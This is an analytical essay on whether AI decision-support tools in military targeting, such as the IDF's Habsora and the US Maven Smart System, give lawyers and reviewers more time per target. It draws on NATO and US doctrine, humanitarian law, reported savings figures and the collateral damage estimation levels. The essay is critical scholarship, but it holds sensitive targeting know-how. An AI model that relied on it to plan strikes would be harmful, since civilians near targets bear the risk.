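# The claim that AI decision support allows closer legal review of each military target

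## The claim and the targeting process it describes

Some militaries and scholars claim that AI decision-support systems take routine work off analysts and lawyers, which lets them examine each proposed strike more closely. These systems analyse data, for example by combining intelligence and forecasting civilian harm, and make suggestions to the people who decide on the use of force. They do not launch attacks themselves.

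Militaries had computer aids for such decisions long before machine learning. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, cite air-defence programs that help crews detect objects in the sky and tools that calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The older programs follow fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output. Newer ones find statistical patterns in large amounts of data, and users often cannot trace how the program produced a given suggestion.

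Two uses of the newer software matter for the claim. One is intelligence fusion, which means combining data from several sources, such as imagery, intercepts and reports, into one picture of a place or person. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have a fusion tool called Habsora ("the Gospel"), which, according to the IDF (2024), combines data sets and suggests to an analyst which buildings or other objects may be linked to an armed group. The other use is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast made before an attack of the harm it will do to civilians and civilian objects. The NZ Herald, citing two people familiar with the system, reported that in the Gaza war the IDF based these estimates on drone footage and on phones connecting to cell towers.

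Whether either kind of software leads to closer review depends on the stage of choosing targets at which it is used and who did that work before.

### A planned strike

Militaries call that procedure targeting. The 2021 edition of NATO's joint targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, divides it into six phases. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) has the same six under slightly different names. To see how the phases fit together, suppose that an intercepted phone call and a satellite image suggest that an armed group keeps rockets in a warehouse at the edge of a town.

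Phase 1 ends before anyone knows about the warehouse. The joint force commander sets objectives and issues targeting guidance, and the North Atlantic Council, where the member states sit, approves the broad sets of targets that the force may attack. Staff also begin to identify entries for the no-strike list, which records the places and people that law or policy protects.

The warehouse enters the process in phase 2, target development, when staff compile enough information about a suspected target for a decision. In the first stage, intelligence analysts open a file and record what the building is, where it stands, what it does for the enemy, why it matters and what it looks like. In the second, they add enough intelligence to make it a candidate for approval. The third stage supplies the further detail planners need for the attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016) sets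 separate requirements for American analysts at each stage for five types of target: facilities, individuals, virtual entities, equipment and organisations.

Two checks follow. Intelligence staff lead quality control, assessing whether the intelligence behind the file is accurate. Operations staff lead validation, asking whether the target still serves the commander's objectives, whether attacking it would comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are credible. The commander or a delegate chairs the validation board, which makes the decision with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. If accepted, the warehouse goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if an attack would need special conditions.

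In phase 3 specialists work out which weapon would do the job and what else it would damage. American forces make this collateral damage estimate using the method in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015). If the expected harm is high, the specialists look for ways to reduce it, such as using a smaller bomb or striking when the street is empty. In phase 4 the commander sets priorities among the proposed targets and gives final approval. If the planners cannot reduce the expected harm, they can brief the commander on the options, and the commander approves or cancels the strike. Phase 5 turns the approved list into orders for particular units. The people who carry out the attack must still call it off if they learn that the warehouse is not a military target or that the civilian harm would be excessive. In phase 6 the staff assess the results, which for NATO includes tracking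 civilian casualties.

NATO wants legal advisers, the military lawyers who advise commanders, involved from the beginning, although they have no phase of their own. It expects them to ask for specific intelligence when they need it to give advice. It also requires formal records of decisions and the advice behind them, especially in phases 2 and 4. The commander remains responsible for the decision.

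A second analyst, an intelligence officer, a lawyer and a commander may each check the warehouse before the attack. All of them count as reviewers here, because the claim is about the checking a target receives, whoever does it.

Writers disagree about how separate these people should be. Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, treats the separation between the intelligence staff who develop targets and the operations staff who choose weapons as a safeguard, because it stops those who carry out strikes from also deciding who deserves one. Cox, a former judge advocate (a military lawyer), replied in a comment beneath Elliott's essay that the two groups work side by side in fusion cells, and that separating them would make targeting worse and raise the risk to civilians. NATO's procedure partly supports both views. One staff is responsible for quality control and the other leads validation, but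 both sit on the same board.

Some software tools cover more than one phase of the targeting process. Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, describe an Israeli system called Fire Factory as a combination of phases 2 and 3. A tool that merges two phases may save time because one person now checks what two people checked before, in which case the time saved also means less review.

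The US Joint Chiefs of Staff also acknowledge in their doctrine that reviewers are scarce. Between quality control and validation, a US commander may ask the wider intelligence agencies to vet a target by giving their own view of what it is and of the risk in attacking it. This step is optional, and an unfavourable answer does not restrict the commander's authority to strike. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because doing so strains the agencies' capacity and takes resources away from the high-risk targets that need analysis most. Without a better tool, the military deals with the shortage by skipping this check for most targets. The claim rests on the same premise, that expert attention is limited and that using less of it on easy cases could leave more for hard ones.

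### A target that will not wait

Now suppose a drone crew sees a truck with a rocket launcher pull out from behind the same warehouse. The truck may be gone in twenty minutes. In military doctrine, striking the warehouse is deliberate targeting and striking the truck is dynamic targeting. The two differ mainly in timing. Dynamic targeting is normally part of current operations, which usually means the present 24-hour period.

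The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standards of diligence for fleeting targets as for others, but accept that staff might describe a fleeting target in less detail before the strike. A target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking it. For time-sensitive targets, the most urgent category, NATO accepts that the commander may have to take more risk.

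The collateral damage estimate can also be shortened or omitted. According to Cox, American forces require the formal estimate only for deliberate targets. In a dynamic strike, someone away from the operations centre makes a shortened field estimate, and no estimate is required when defending troops under attack. The law of armed conflict applies in all three situations, as Cox stresses, but the last two leave less written record of how forces applied it. Outsiders cannot easily find out more about the process because the detailed American manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

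Staff have sometimes examined a fleeting target well before it appears. They may have known about a particular missile launcher for months, prepared a full file and planned the attack, and lacked only its location. Targets that nobody anticipated get the least examination, because staff have to develop, validate and approve them while they are still in view.

Software could help review in either kind of strike. There may be days to review the warehouse strike, and the limit is how many staff hours the headquarters can spare. For the truck, the limit is how long the chance to strike lasts. In an invented example, a crew has twenty minutes and needs fifteen of them to assemble a picture of the vehicle and its surroundings, which leaves five for deciding. Software that cut the fifteen minutes to five would triple the time for the decision, provided that the commander chose to use the whole window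 rather than fire ten minutes sooner.

### The rules that reviewers apply

Reviewers work under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Its central rule for targeting, called distinction, allows attackers to aim only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and at military objectives. An object such as a warehouse is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If there is doubt whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action, NATO tells its staffs to presume that it is not.

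Attackers can apply the principle of distinction only if they know what they are targeting. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, therefore requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Israel and the United States are not parties to the Protocol, but Mimran and Dahan note that the duty to take precautions, including verification, is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

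What that duty requires depends mostly on the meaning of "feasible", which NATO defines as what is practicable in all the circumstances at the time, using all the information reasonably available. The word allows for the difference between the warehouse and the truck, but lawyers can still disagree about whether a military must check more once better tools make more checking practicable.

The reviewer next assesses proportionality. Even a lawful target may not be attacked if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A collateral damage estimate covers the expected harm but not the value of destroying the rockets, and no formula converts the two into a common unit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a special role under the Geneva Conventions, insists in *Decisions, Decisions,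 Decisions* that a person must make this determination, whatever technical aids that person consults. A faster estimate therefore lets the reviewer start weighing harm against advantage sooner, but the weighing remains as hard as before.

States disagree on some details of what a reviewer must check. When NATO issued the previous edition of its doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), the United States entered a reservation to one paragraph. Under that paragraph, planners choosing between targets that offer a similar advantage were to take the one with the least risk of collateral damage.

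None of these rules requires a lawyer to examine each strike. Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to ensure that legal advisers are available "when necessary" to advise commanders at the appropriate level, but it leaves each military to decide which files the lawyers read. NATO doctrine goes further and requires a legal assessment before any engagement, but a trained commander can make that assessment without a lawyer. Cox, who has taken part in thousands of reviews, regards having a lawyer read every file as best practice where staffing allows, but thinks staffing will not always allow it in large-scale combat.

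Cox adds that on several occasions a concern raised in such a review averted a strike that would have killed or injured civilians. This is one person's recollection, and Cox offers it while defending military practice. Still, it is direct testimony that legal review can change outcomes, which is why the claim matters in practice. The law mostly leaves the amount of review to policy and staffing, so a tool that changes the workload could increase or reduce it.

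### Who makes the claim, and in what strength

The IDF has made nearly the full claim. In a question-and-answer list on its June 2024 web page about data technologies in intelligence, as updated on 19 October 2026, it says that technology can help analysts organise and cross-reference large volumes of information more efficiently, allowing personnel to "focus on assessment, verification, and decision-making."

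That sentence is about how people, mainly intelligence analysts, divide their attention. The IDF does not say that each target receives more review time than before, or how much more. The page mentions lawyers elsewhere, as a source of considerations that the commander weighs. It also sets out the IDF's procedures, under which an analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification and an operational commander decides on the strike. It is disputed whether practice in Gaza matched those procedures.

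On the same page, the IDF also claims that the tools compile intelligence more efficiently than manual work, make analyses more precise and reduce the risk of errors. These are separate claims about speed and accuracy, and neither amounts to closer review. A well-organised file could let an officer reach the right answer in five minutes where a poor one led to the wrong answer in thirty, so accuracy would rise while review got shorter. Accuracy can also fall while review gets longer, if an officer spends an extra hour on a misleading file. A military could therefore have good evidence of speed and accuracy but none that anyone examines each target for longer or more carefully.

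Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, and Dahan describe the process from the lawyers' perspective. In their account, the machine's suggestion comes very early, during intelligence gathering. It then goes to a target room, they write, where legal advisers, operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers revise it and at times reject it. The lawyers there examine the facts as well as distinction, proportionality and precautions.

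This argument holds that close review takes place after the software has generated a target, not that the software makes the review closer. Mimran and Dahan do not say that anyone in the target room has more time because of it. They worry instead that rapid generation of targets, together with a commander's limited time for a full review, could fall short of the duty to take all feasible precautions, although they think the later stages of IDF review seem to address the concern. They also recommend separate approval and examination by lawyers in every case, which suggests they were not confident that the tools had already brought this about.

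The same two writers, with two colleagues, made a much-repeated version of the speed claim in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024). They wrote that Habsora produced 200 possible targets within seconds, a task that would once have taken numerous analysts several weeks. (The two articles differ on whether this was in the 2021 fighting in Gaza or in the war that began in 2023.) If the comparison is fair, Habsora saves an enormous amount of time in suggesting targets. But each of the 200 still needs an analyst, an approving officer and a commander, so faster suggestions can create a backlog for them. *Beyond the Headlines* concedes that the speed and volume of such decisions strain human capacity.

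Producing more targets was also an aim from the start. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, the government announced a targeting directorate in 2019 to produce targets for the armed forces, after earlier conflicts in which the air force ran out of them within a few weeks. This purpose gives little reason to expect the directorate to use spare time for closer review rather than for producing more targets, although it may still examine each one with care.

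American strategy, as INSS (2026) summarises it, also prioritises speed. It uses a set of "Pace-Setting Projects" to bring AI into operational decisions, from the processing of intelligence onwards, and aims to let the United States move faster than its rivals. A military could fully meet that aim even if the time it spent on each target stayed the same or fell.

The most careful version of the claim comes from the ICRC, which published its own observations alongside a study of these systems that it had commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. The ICRC reports that "some" argue that quicker, wider and more complex analysis of information can help commanders comply with the law and reduce the risk to civilians. It accepts part of this argument, since commanders must assess the information available to them from all sources, and decision-support systems "may offer benefits" here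 if militaries design and use them appropriately.

The ICRC attaches demanding conditions. Users must be able to understand and challenge what the system gives them, check it against another source, and disregard it. They must also have time to deliberate. The ICRC includes this last condition because it sees militaries adopting the systems partly to shorten the time between identifying a target and acting against it. It points out that slowing down, which soldiers call tactical patience, is a recognised way of reducing civilian casualties. On this view, a military has to arrange closer review deliberately, because the software's speed will not produce it.

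Nadibaidze and colleagues find a similar pattern in the wider debate. Those who stress the opportunities put greater speed, scale and efficiency first, and treat humanitarian advantages as something that might follow. Nadibaidze and colleagues also object to the word "support", because using it assumes that the system strengthens the human role, which still needs to be shown.

### The four steps

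The full claim combines a statement about software with several statements about how headquarters behave, and it holds only if all of the following are true.

1. The tools save staff time.
2. The time reaches the people who review targets.
3. Commanders do not spend it on more strikes.
4. The longer review is a better one.

The first step, that the tools save analysts time, holds only if the time saved exceeds the time spent on the new work they create. Someone must check the suggestions and discard the bad ones, and a tool that produces many more candidates than analysts used to find may leave them busier than before. Comparing the seconds a tool takes with the weeks analysts took is of little use unless the comparison includes the hours spent checking the tool's output.

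The second step is harder to support for legal review specifically, because fusion tools mostly relieve intelligence analysts in phase 2, which does not directly give lawyers more time. The tools could still help indirectly. A lawyer who receives a complete file does not have to send it back and wait for missing information, and a headquarters that needs fewer analysts might eventually pay for more lawyers. Both effects would require a decision, or at least a change in how work moves between offices.

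The third step depends on how many targets a force wants. If it wants to strike only a few, or faces tight political limits on striking them, it may have no use for the saved hours except review. If it wants as many targets as it can get, it can spend those hours producing more of them instead. The claim is therefore likely to be true in some campaigns and false in others, even when the software is identical.

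Extra time adds little to a legal review if reviewers spend it agreeing with the machine. They work from a file that the machine has helped to prepare, and people are prone to automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence. The ICRC raises a related concern that when one system merges many analytical steps that each once involved a person, the remaining human may only be able to trust the output or reject it.

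Each step can also hold only partly. If a tool saves ten staff hours on a target, half of those hours reach reviewers, and extra strikes absorb half of the reviewers' share, two and a half hours are left for closer review. That time could still be useful, but whether it is depends on the fourth step. If any step fails, the software could still have other benefits, such as greater accuracy, but those need their own evidence.

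### What to measure

Scrutiny per target here means how closely reviewers examine one proposed target. An investigator could in principle measure four parts of it: the time reviewers spend, the number of independent sources behind the file, the hours of observation, and how ready reviewers are to reject the target.

Reviewer time is the simplest to average, since it is the total hours that reviewers work on targets divided by the number of targets they review. It includes both routine work, such as finding documents, matching coordinates or chasing a missing image, and judgement time, which is spent weighing the case. If a lawyer spends an hour on a file, thirty minutes of it searching, a tool could cut the total to forty minutes and the searching to five, which would raise judgement time from thirty minutes to thirty-five. The two kinds of time overlap somewhat, because an analyst who assembles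 a file by hand sometimes notices that two reports contradict each other.

Sources corroborate each other only if they are independent. A database entry, a location fix and an intercepted message look like three sources, but if they all trace back to one handset they are closer to one, and the person carrying that handset today may not be the person in the file. This is harder to see when fusion combines them into a single picture. The ICRC asks that users be able to check an output against another source, but that check is useful only if the other source was not used to produce the output.

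Hours of observation matter because much of what a reviewer needs to know changes over time. A warehouse that looks empty at noon may have a family sleeping in it at night. What observation shows about who is at a place and how they move is called pattern of life. A count of observation hours should also include how recent they are, since a week of footage from last month may be less useful than an hour from this morning.

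Reviewers' readiness to reject targets is the hardest of the four to interpret. The obvious measure is the share of proposed targets that reviewers turn down or send back for more work. A review that never rejects anything is probably a formality. But the rate can also fall because better preparation removes weak candidates earlier, or rise because a machine suggests many poor targets. A better test would be to put known errors into target files and count how many the reviewers catch. An army can do this in an exercise, but it would be wrong to do it in a war.

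NATO requires formal records, so some of these figures ought to be recoverable inside its headquarters, but outsiders seldom see them. Elliott tried to work out how many lawyers served the Israeli command responsible for Gaza, but the number appeared to be closely held, so Elliott had to rely on an estimate from Mimran.

Average review time can also mislead when the mix of planned and fleeting targets changes. Suppose that reviewers spend ten hours on each planned target and one hour on each fleeting one, and that four in five strikes are planned. The average is 8.2 hours. New software then raises the times to twelve hours and one and a half, but it also makes fleeting targets so much easier to find that they become half of all strikes. The average falls to 6.75 hours. It would then be true both that each kind of target gets closer review and that the average strike gets less. The ICRC already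 sees decision-support systems moving down the chain of command into tactical operations and dynamic targeting, so the mix may well shift toward fleeting targets. Any figure for scrutiny per target should therefore be reported by kind of strike, alongside the comparison that the claim implies, which is how much scrutiny the same force would have given the same kind of target without the tool.

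## What intelligence fusion tools save, and what they cannot speed up

Most of the public evidence that fusion tools save staff time concerns one American product, the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later built the platform that staff now use. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says that the platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025 and that American forces have used it in the 2026 war with Iran.

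Much of what outsiders know about Maven comes from one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, whose book *Project Maven* appeared in 2026. Kraus (2026), reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, praises its hundreds of interviews and neutral tone but acknowledges that Manson's sources may sometimes have given her a curated view. Several figures below appeared in different outlets but come from her reporting, so they do not corroborate one another.

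### From data feed to strike order

Suppose the warehouse from the earlier example stands in an area that Maven covers. Data about it arrive from many places. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources through the platform, according to CSIS, which cites Manson's work. Such sources can include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Before Maven, many of them came in incompatible formats, and analysts might have to compare printouts from terminals in different locations.

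Computer-vision programs, which learn to recognise kinds of object from example images, then search the pictures. When a program finds something that resembles a truck beside the warehouse, a yellow box appears around it on the analyst's screen. The program's label for the object can be coarse. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson recalled an early case in which Microsoft, one of the suppliers, found finer categories too hard and settled for two, people and vehicles. A reviewer can't tell from the label "person" whether someone is a fighter or a child. Manson said the programs have improved since.

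The platform shows the detection on a map with anything else the feeds contain about that spot. If someone made a suspicious call from the warehouse last week, the analyst can see the call and the truck together instead of searching two systems. Analysts are still responsible for confirming or rejecting the machine's labels.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, came later. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that in the Iran war these models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not pick targets out of imagery. A former technology chief of the programme told her that they can also take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. An analyst might ask in ordinary English how often trucks have stopped at the warehouse at night, instead of searching the records by hand.

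Once someone accepts the warehouse as a possible target, the file moves into an approval workflow. The platform proposes aircraft or other weapons, which a user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. CSIS's account of the Pentagon's public demonstrations mentions no legal adviser, although a demonstration might well leave one out. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a fuller sequence in Army exercises, where staff filter the candidates down to lawful and valid targets and the software sends each request up the chain of command. One interface now covers American targeting doctrine from target development in phase 2 to the assessment of results in phase 6.

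Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the official account of the gain in March 2026. He said staff used to do this work "in about eight or nine systems" and moved detections between them by hand. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report by Lyngaas, notes that Palantir posted the video of his remarks, so it also served as advertising. The claim is still plausible, because copying a coordinate from one program into another takes time, invites errors and teaches staff nothing about the target. But a count of systems does not show how many hours staff spent moving data between them.

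Bringing the work into one place can also change who sees a target. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until 2021, was fighting to go around the intelligence side and deliver AI straight to operations. If some of the time saved comes from bypassing an office that used to look at the target, the target also gets less review.

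### What the savings figures measure

Cukor also gave the figure that best fits the claim about closer review. In a March 2026 interview that CSIS quotes, he said that before such tools, people spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. In a forty-hour week, that leaves 72 minutes for analysis. If software halved the gathering time and analysts kept the saved hours for analysis, they would have more than twenty hours a week for it. Even if Cukor exaggerated and the split was 80 to 20, halving the gathering time would triple the time for analysis. When routine work takes up most of the week, even a modest saving can add a lot of time for judgement. However, these are round numbers from one man, who founded the project, and they describe intelligence work rather than legal review.

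The best-known comparison of staff sizes comes from Probasco, whose team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one development exercise. The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, had been refining Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Its targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff who handled time-critical targets in the American-led war in Iraq.

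Probasco does not say which measure of performance the two cells matched on, and leaves out operational details because the system is in use. The exercises range from simulations to live fire at practice targets. They can show that twenty people are able to find targets and pass them to the gunners, but not how carefully those people would examine a building with families next door. The Pentagon describes Scarlet Dragon as an innovation event for testing and integrating technology, which is a different purpose from measuring the review of targets.

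Even if the comparison is accurate, it does not show closer review. If the two cells handled similar numbers of targets, each target in the exercise received about a hundredth of the labour. A headquarters would have to assign some of the other 1,980 people, or their hours, to checking targets for review to become closer.

Probasco also reports that Army leaders want units in the future to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If a cell of twenty people made all of these decisions, each decision would get 1.2 minutes of one person's time. That figure is only a rough guide to the intended pace, because the Army may intend to spread the work more widely and many dismissals would be easy.

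Other officials have described savings in elapsed time. Breaking Defense (2025) quoted Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which was then running part of the Maven programme. He said that in a recent exercise, one targeting cell's timeline "from sensing to target engagement" had dropped from hours to minutes. Whitworth was promoting his own agency's product, and his example covers only one cell in one exercise. The interval from sensing to engagement includes the legal review, so reviewers cannot have spent longer than those minutes on the targets unless they had examined them beforehand.

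Manson's figure for daily capacity is larger and harder to interpret. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS also cites a fivefold gain from her book and attributes it to an unnamed NGA official, who said it came on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Neither account defines "processing" a target, which could mean anything from drawing a box around a truck to completing a file.

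Figures from operations are much lower. When the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help Ukraine after the 2022 invasion, it gave Ukrainian forces, who carried out the strikes, 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest, Kraus reports. In Iran, American forces settled into a pace of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The figure of 5,000 is therefore more likely to be the number of targets the software can handle than the number people have examined.

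If a force did use that capacity, it would need many more reviewers. If each target takes one person fifteen minutes, a thousand targets a day require 250 hours of review, or about 31 people working eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 require 1,250 hours, or about 156 people. Lyngaas reports that as data analytics and then AI allowed more strikes, the military needed more people to review and approve potential targets. The report covers remarks by Michael Kurilla, the retired general who ran Central Command during the 2025 bombing of Iran.

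The boldest claim comes from Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, in a March 2026 Bloomberg interview that Democracy Now! rebroadcast. He said that 50 to 100 people needed six months to plan about a thousand targets for the second Gulf War, while in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. At forty hours a week, that comes to about 2.4 minutes per target.

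The same arithmetic gives 52 to 104 hours of work per target for the earlier war, so Sankar's figures imply that planning became at least 1,300 times faster. Multiplying the NGA official's tenfold and fivefold gains gives only a fiftyfold gain. A gap this large suggests that planners in the two wars were doing different jobs. Perhaps the person in 2026 was finishing plans from files that analysts had built up over years, in which case the two weeks leave out most of the work.

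Sankar's company sells the system, so this is a vendor's claim, and it concerns planning work. The planner's 2.4 minutes per target doesn't show how long lawyers and commanders spent reviewing each of the 2,000 targets, which could have been hours or no time at all. The planner cannot have examined each target closely in 2.4 minutes, so any close examination must have happened elsewhere.

None of these savings account for the time spent weeding out the tools' mistakes. In Somalia, where the military first used Maven's algorithms in the field, special operators found them useless and disconnected them. The operators later found some use for the software, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But Kraus reports that more than half of its detections at that stage were wrong. According to Probasco, soldiers in the 18th Airborne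 Corps switched algorithms off when they noticed the accuracy falling. The corps's deputy commander gave Maven a "C" in an interview for AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

Those judgements date from 2024 or earlier, and the software has changed since. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when Al-Monitor asked how the software performed in the Iran war, so outsiders have little newer evidence.

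A force can save time by hardly checking targets. One officer told Manson that working with Maven meant agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession, "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media adds that the officer could see little of why the machine had flagged each target. CSIS states that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but cites no test of this. It infers this because the interface lets people validate the machine's labels, which this officer also had the chance to do.

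The first step of the claim, that these tools save time, is still probably true for analysts. The tools replace printouts and manual copying, and soldiers, officials and contractors all describe large gains. But nobody quoted here gives a figure that subtracts the hours spent checking the output, and none of the figures are for time saved by lawyers.

### Checks that depend on elapsed time

The staffing figures concern labour, which a force can reduce with software or increase by hiring. Stewart and Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser at the ICRC, argued in a 2023 blog post that some important checks depend instead on how much time passes. They were responding to a version of the claim about closer review, that faster software leaves more time for tactical patience before the final decision to attack. They think this risks oversimplifying how militaries choose targets, because extra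 time helps people see more, understand more and develop more options at every stage, including the stages that the software shortens.

Establishing a pattern of life is the clearest example of work that intelligence fusion tools cannot speed up. Learning whether workers come to a warehouse only on weekdays takes about a week of watching. More analysts would not shorten the wait, because the workers' movements have to happen before anyone can observe them.

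Stewart and Hinds point to the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of the city. The commander of Central Command said his forces did not have "the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". Stewart and Hinds argue that older drone footage would not have helped, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people behaved and moved around the city.

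The commander's explanation calls for some caution, because a military that has just killed ten civilians can more comfortably blame a shortage of time than a misreading of what it saw. Both may have contributed. If the explanation is right, faster staff work could have helped in Kabul only by leaving more hours for surveillance.

One member of the Maven team drew a different lesson from the strike, which American forces carried out without Maven. According to Kraus, this person wrote on LinkedIn that the ten Afghans would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the effort to put AI on drone feeds. The argument is about accuracy, since better software might have noticed something in the video that people missed, but it is a guess by someone with a stake in the project. It also does not address the point about pattern of life, because a program can stop a strike by recognising a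 child on the screen but cannot recognise one who has not yet come into view.

Analysts might use software to predict the pattern instead of waiting to observe it. In a separate report on decision-support systems for commanders, CSET distinguishes predictions that follow from physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which it says accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. A program can therefore predict where a shell will land much more reliably than when a family will come home.

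### When faster processing leaves more time to watch

The reply to Stewart and Hinds is that staff often have to do the paperwork and watch the target within the same period. Suppose that the rockets will leave the warehouse at dawn, ten hours from now, and that staff need four hours to assemble a file before anyone will assign a drone to the building. That leaves six hours for observation. If software cuts the four hours to one, the drone can watch for nine hours, and the reviewers see most of the night.

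Finishing a target's file sooner can add hours of observation only if staff must complete the file before observation begins. If a drone is already circling when they open the file, finishing sooner adds no hours, although it may free an analyst to examine the images more carefully.

As in the example of the truck, the commander must also be willing to use all the time before the deadline. A deadline set by the enemy doesn't change when the staff work faster, but a commander who wants a fast tempo may respond to their speed by setting an earlier one.

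The time gained must also be long enough to observe the danger to civilians. With three more hours of surveillance, analysts can learn who sleeps in a warehouse that night, but they are unlikely to learn that a market fills the street once a week.

Finally, software that finds targets faster does not give a force more aircraft to watch them with. If a force keeps 100 drones in the air around the clock, it gets 2,400 hours of observation a day. Spread evenly over 1,000 possible targets, that is 2.4 hours each. If fusion software raises the number of possible targets to 5,000 and the force pursues all of them, each gets 29 minutes. A real force would not divide the hours evenly, but it would still have to choose between watching fewer candidates and watching each for less time.

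Software is more likely to add to observation where footage already exists. CSIS reports that during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. Maxar's chief technology officer estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's satellite imagery. If last week's video of the warehouse is in an archive unwatched, the time needed to film it has already passed, and a program that searches it for people arriving at night gives reviewers hours of observation they would otherwise not have had.

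The objection about old footage from Kabul applies here only if life around the target has changed since the drone recorded it. Last week's footage may be a good guide to tonight behind a stable front line, but it is a poor guide in a city that has just changed hands, so a reviewer needs to know which situation applies. The approach also depends on a drone having filmed the right street.

### Understanding and options

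Stewart and Hinds also worry that planners lose understanding when software does the preparatory work. They argue that people come to understand a complicated situation by working through it, and they quote Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. A planner who receives a finished course of action from a machine may not know what it depends on or what else was possible. They add that automated aids can make users less alert.

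How much understanding staff lose by using Maven depends on which work the software takes over. They lose little when they no longer have to move detections from one system to another. But Maven also proposes weapons for a strike, and Palantir has demonstrated a language model that suggests whole courses of action. A planner who has to choose a bomb for a warehouse must ask what is next door, but can skip that question by taking the top entry on a ranked list. Understanding is therefore more at risk when the software drafts plans than when it fetches documents, even if both save the same number of hours.

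A longer wait also creates options outside staff work. Other units can move into position to help, the commander may find a way to avoid using force, and civilians can take shelter or leave after a warning. Finishing the file early does not help the people living beside the warehouse pack or walk any faster. But if the attack is fixed for dawn and the file is ready at midnight instead of three in the morning, the warning can go out three hours sooner.

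## How collateral damage estimates are made and automated

Intelligence fusion tools help staff build the file on a target. The other software behind the claim has a narrower use: producing the collateral damage estimate, which a legal adviser uses directly to assess proportionality.

Most of the public detail comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction 3160.01B, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). The Joint Chiefs have since replaced that edition, and American analysts now train on 3160.01E, dated July 2024, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026). The course still has a lesson on each of the five levels in the 2015 text, which is therefore a fair guide to the method's structure, though not to every current rule. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands and a NATO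 centre in Britain use the same course material.

### Five questions and five levels

Under the 2015 instruction, staff must answer five questions before attacking any target:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or hazards such as toxic chemicals within reach of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still accomplish the mission?
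4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

The levels let analysts answer the middle three questions with no more work than the case needs. At each level, the analyst looks up a distance called the collateral effects radius and measures it outward from the edge of the target or from the point where the bomb should land. If nothing civilian is inside that area, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves up a level, where more exact assumptions about the weapon usually shrink the radius.

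The radius allows for a miss as well as for the explosion. A miss can result from error in the weapon's guidance or in the target's estimated location. Each error is expressed as the radius of a circle that should contain 90 percent of cases, and the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. Errors of 4 metres and 3 metres would give a total of 5 metres.

For a precision-guided bomb, the levels work like this:

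| Level | What the analyst assumes | What happens if civilian objects are inside the area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any conventional weapon in the American inventory | Go to Level 2 |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon | Go to Level 3 |
| 3 | One particular warhead and fuze | Go to Level 4, or to Level 5 if the civilians are outdoors |
| 4 | A warhead that explodes underground or inside the target, and a known type of neighbouring building | Go to Level 5 |
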